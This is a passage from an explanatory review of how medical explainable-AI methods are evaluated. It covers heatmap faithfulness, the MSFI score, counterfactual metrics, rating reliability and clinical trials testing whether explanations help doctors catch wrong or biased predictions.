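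Good results did not transfer between tests. The ranking of methods on tumours did not predict their ranking on knees, and the ranking on synthetic tumours did not predict the ranking on real ones. A hospital therefore can't safely choose a heatmap method just because it did well on a different task. Guided backpropagation was the only method that did well across the tumour tests, but it had already failed another faithfulness test, in which its heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and co-workers randomised the layers near a network's output.

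### A score based on neurosurgeons' criteria

The surgeons judged a heatmap by whether it emphasised the important scan types and whether it highlighted the right features in each. Jin and colleagues turned these criteria into a score called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), where a modality is a type of scan:

MSFI = Σ φ(m) × share(m) / Σ φ(m)

Here φ(m) is the importance of scan type m to the network, and share(m) is the fraction of that scan's highlighting inside an expert's outline. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

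Suppose a network uses two scan types with importances of 0.8 and 0.2. In a heatmap, 90% of the highlighting on the more important scan falls inside the tumour, compared with 30% on the other scan. The MSFI is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the percentages were swapped, it would be 0.42. A simpler score that ignores importance would be 0.60 in both cases if both scans had the same total highlighting.

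MSFI needs no new ratings, because the tumour outlines came from a public dataset. For the knee images, a member of the team with a medical degree drew boxes around the whole meniscus, which takes less skill than marking the tear.

The correlation between MSFI and the surgeons' average ratings was 0.59, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The simpler score had a correlation of 0.57, so weighting the scan types added almost nothing. A correlation of 0.59 is fairly good for an automatic score, but it concerns how plausible the explanations look. Jin and colleagues warn against choosing an explanation method by its MSFI, because a method whose explanations always look sensible could persuade doctors to accept wrong predictions.

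*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found a much weaker link between a computed score and clinicians' opinions. It compared the features that clinicians and the AI gave as reasons for a diagnosis. The overlap score was twice the number of shared reasons divided by the total length of the two lists. If each list has three reasons and they share two, the score is 4 / 6 = 0.67. Across 871 images where the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, which was statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. Because trust also depends on much besides the explanation, it was likely to correlate less with overlap than ratings of the explanation itself would.

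### Does an odd explanation signal a wrong prediction?

Informative plausibility matters because doctors use an explanation's plausibility to decide whether to accept a prediction. Jin and colleagues used MSFI to test whether that strategy works.

On the tumours, a heatmap's MSFI tended to be higher when the network gave its prediction a higher probability, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.60. A doctor can read that probability directly, so comparing right and wrong predictions is more useful. For six of the 16 methods, MSFI was significantly higher when the network was right. Occlusion showed the clearest difference, with a median of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones.

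Even for occlusion, the scores for right and wrong predictions overlapped so much that a doctor could not have used the heatmap to spot errors. The tumours' grade also explained part of the difference, since high-grade tumours had higher scores whether or not the network was right. Among high-grade predictions, only occlusion and one similar method still showed a difference, and among lower-grade predictions no method did. The researchers also pooled the results of five networks that had examined the same patients, which makes the evidence for the tumour differences look stronger than it is. On the knees, none of the methods they tested separated right from wrong predictions.

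Jin and colleagues conclude that all 16 methods are unsuitable for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. Failing on truthfulness is a good reason to reject them, but the failure on informative plausibility is harder to attribute to the heatmaps. If the fictional deterioration model's risks are accurate, 90 of every 100 patients with high lactate, low blood pressure and confusion will deteriorate. The model receives the same findings for all 100, so their Shapley values are identical, and no faithful explanation could look odd only for the 10 false alarms. Similarly, a tumour network can rely on the right area of an image and still misclassify the tumour. An explanation can expose an error only if the model relied on something it shouldn't have, such as a laterality marker.

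Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, tested the same idea with doctors' own judgements instead of a score. Their network used an MRI scan and 18 items of clinical information to predict whether rectal cancer had spread to lymph nodes in the pelvis. A radiologist, a surgeon and a radiation oncologist agreed on a rating for each attention map, based on how much of the attention fell on the lymph-node area. They also ranked the 18 clinical items by relevance, and the researchers compared this ranking with the network's ranking for each patient.

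Among 100 test patients, neither kind of agreement was related to whether the prediction was correct (correlations of 0.03 and −0.03). An uncertainty score that used no explanation did better, with a correlation of −0.30, meaning that less certain predictions were more often wrong. The researchers computed this score by running the network on 100 altered versions of each scan and measuring how much its output varied. Adding the doctors' agreement to the calculation weakened the correlation slightly, to −0.28.

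The network's poor accuracy limits what this result can show. The network was right for 60 of the 100 patients, while answering "no spread" every time would have been right for 57. The attention maps may also have misrepresented the network, in which case the doctors were not judging how it actually worked.

### Counterfactuals rated by the public

MSFI follows criteria that surgeons described, but most metrics for counterfactuals come from technical ideas about what a good counterfactual should be and may not match what people value. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these metrics with ratings from 167 members of the public. About 24 people rated each of 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation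 was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into one quality score.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | how many features the counterfactual changes |
| Proximity | how large the changes are |
| Closeness | how far the new record is from real cases in the training data |
| Diversity | how unrelated the changed features are to one another |
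| Oracle score | whether a second model also assigns the new record to the desired class |
| Trust score | whether the new record is nearer to real cases of its new class than to cases of other classes |
| Completeness | whether the changes cover the features with the largest Shapley values |

Only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (0.307). The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value. For the fictional alarm, a counterfactual that removes confusion from a patient's record would have a high trust score if the altered record resembled the records of patients who had not set off the alarm more than those of patients who had.

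The overall figures combine subjects with very different results. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, some correlations were positive (0.37 to 0.52), which suggests a preference for more information. For heart disease, the only clearly clinical subject, no correlation was significant. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

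The direction of these preferences is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing the scale before computing the correlations. If nobody reversed it, a higher trust score went with worse ratings. The main finding holds either way, because six of the seven correlations are close to zero.

Combining the metrics did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean rating. In the example they examined most closely, satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, the best combination explained 33% of the variation. With 25 explanations and so many attempts, that could easily be luck.

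These raters were not clinicians, so the results do not show how doctors would rate the same counterfactuals. But the contrast with MSFI suggests that a metric is more likely to match people's ratings if its designers first find out what those people look for.

### How much noisy ratings limit a correlation

A low correlation can be the fault of the ratings instead of the metric. If a surgeon rates the same heatmap 7 on Monday and 4 on Friday, no metric can match both. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than random error, and it limits the correlation that researchers can observe:

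observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

Suppose a metric has a reliability of 0.9 and a clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.3. Even if the metric tracked quality perfectly, its correlation with the ratings could not exceed √(0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.52 on average, so an observed correlation of 0.45 would be excellent.

Averaging several clinicians' ratings raises the ceiling, because their random errors partly cancel out. If one clinician's ratings have reliability R, the average of k clinicians' ratings has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

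| Clinicians rating each explanation | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study did not agree well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.528, below the usual minimum of 0.667, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.009. Kappa is probably so low because it counts ratings of 6 and 7 as complete disagreement. If 0.528 is the reliability of a single surgeon's ratings and MSFI has no random error, the highest possible correlation between the two is about 0.73. The researchers used average ratings, for which the maximum should be higher, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the gap between the observed correlation of 0.59 and a perfect one.

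The counterfactual metrics' correlations with participants' ratings may be weak partly because the counterfactuals were of similar quality. They all came from one method, and their average ratings varied little, so a more varied set might produce stronger correlations. Noise in the ratings does not explain the weakness. Individual participants agreed poorly, but about 24 of them rated each counterfactual. Even if the average ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, the highest observable correlation would be 0.71, and an observed correlation of 0.1 would correspond to a true one of 0.14.

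The ceiling also applies to language models that judge explanations, since the clinicians in Yeo and colleagues' study barely agreed about individual patients. But the formula covers only random error. If ten doctors all prefer heatmaps that match the anatomy, regardless of what the network used, their average rating will be very reliable but still won't measure faithfulness.

### Can an explanation protect doctors from a biased model?

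Jabbour and co-workers (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the nine descriptions came with AI predictions. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that three of these were from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.

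Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Healthcare Dive reports that the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model (the table's figures are rounded), a difference that was not statistically significant. One of the biased models associated old age with pneumonia. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density outside the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, but the patient did not have it.

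That heatmap had informative plausibility because it looked unreasonable when the model was wrong. A radiologist scoring it against an outline of the lungs would have given it a very low mark. Yet the heatmap did not prevent the wrong diagnosis. An explanation can therefore pass Jin and colleagues' fourth criterion without protecting the patient, since someone still has to notice the problem and act on it.

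Another randomised trial, published in 2024, compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. The 220 US physicians who took part, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the important areas, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

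| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | Physicians' accuracy with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes than with comparison images when the AI's advice was correct, and there was no significant difference when it was wrong. Three-quarters of the advice was correct, so overall accuracy works out to about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with comparison images. Physicians also accepted advice with boxes more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes seem to have helped by making physicians more willing to agree, which is an advantage only if the AI is usually right.

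Physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ significantly between the two groups. A hospital relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the boxes, even though they raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right. The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show that either kind is better than none. Radiologists also prepared the explanations by hand, so there was no model for them to be faithful to.

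### Trials in which explanations helped

Explanations made radiologists more accurate in the medical experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with help from either an explainable AI or one that gave no explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

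Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. Radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of healthy patients with explanations and 68% without, as inferred from the averages. A good explanation should have this effect, because a radiologist who can see what the AI marked may recognise it as harmless.

The form of a written explanation can also affect how well clinicians decide. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) found that radiologists performed best when a language model explained its advice step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, even though doctors use such lists all the time. A metric that rewarded familiar clinical formats would therefore have favoured the list, despite its greater risk.

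Other favourable results are weaker evidence of safety. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so an explanation that simply persuaded clinicians to agree would also have improved their accuracy.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

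| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Perceived clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Some of the studies behind the encouraging figure for decisions compared explained AI with no AI at all. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but the heatmap added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which had matched the importance of the scan types better than any other method in Jin and colleagues' tumour test, so a good score on one faithfulness test did not bring a measurable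 improvement in diagnosis here.

The reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 45 emergency department physicians received accurate predictions with heatmaps while treating real patients, and their diagnoses did not change. In another, a study of breast cancer, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. One of the safety studies tested clinicians on cases chosen because the AI was wrong, and they followed the AI in 86% of them.

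### Satisfaction without better performance

Ratings can fail to predict performance because people may like an uninformative explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* with placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information. Their 189 participants, who were not clinicians, chose the best age for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each, then took a test of ten more without help.

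During practice, one group received real explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group received placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group received none.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| Real | 2.52 |
| None | 2.87 |
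| Placebo | 3.05 |

The group with real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. Compared with the group that got no explanation, its errors were not quite significantly smaller (p = 0.073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

Satisfaction with the AI was unrelated to a person's errors (a correlation of −0.07). People who said that practice had prepared them well, or that the explanations had helped them understand, made smaller errors (−0.39 and −0.32). However, neither rating differed significantly between the real and placebo explanations. These ratings seem to reflect how well people thought they were doing rather than how good the explanation was.

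Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand AI output. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues review, 27 ophthalmologists rated their understanding of six kinds of output, and their ratings often differed from their measured comprehension.

Asking about trust is also a problem because a good explanation should sometimes reduce it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI fell when the explanation exposed errors. Similarly, a neurosurgeon in Jin and colleagues' study would not trust a system that relied on areas outside the tumour, but would be reassured that the system had revealed this. Both explanations would score poorly on a questionnaire about trust.

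Researchers can run a version of the placebo test with doctors. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with a recommended dose, and finally with an explanation whose factors and contributions the researchers had secretly shuffled. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled and genuine explanations, the content of the explanations does not improve their decisions.

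### Has any study measured the whole chain?

None of these studies reported how an automatic metric, clinicians' ratings and clinicians' decisions were all related for the same explanations. Jin and colleagues came close, as their survey also asked the neurosurgeons to grade each tumour with the network's help, but the paper compares MSFI only with their ratings. The melanoma study had an overlap score, trust ratings and diagnoses for the same images. However, calculating the score required each clinician to list their own reasons first, so it doesn't replace expert annotation.

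Ud Din and colleagues' review sorts results into six categories, all about how clinicians respond to an explanation. It does not record whether a study also calculated a faithfulness score, so it can't provide a wider count.
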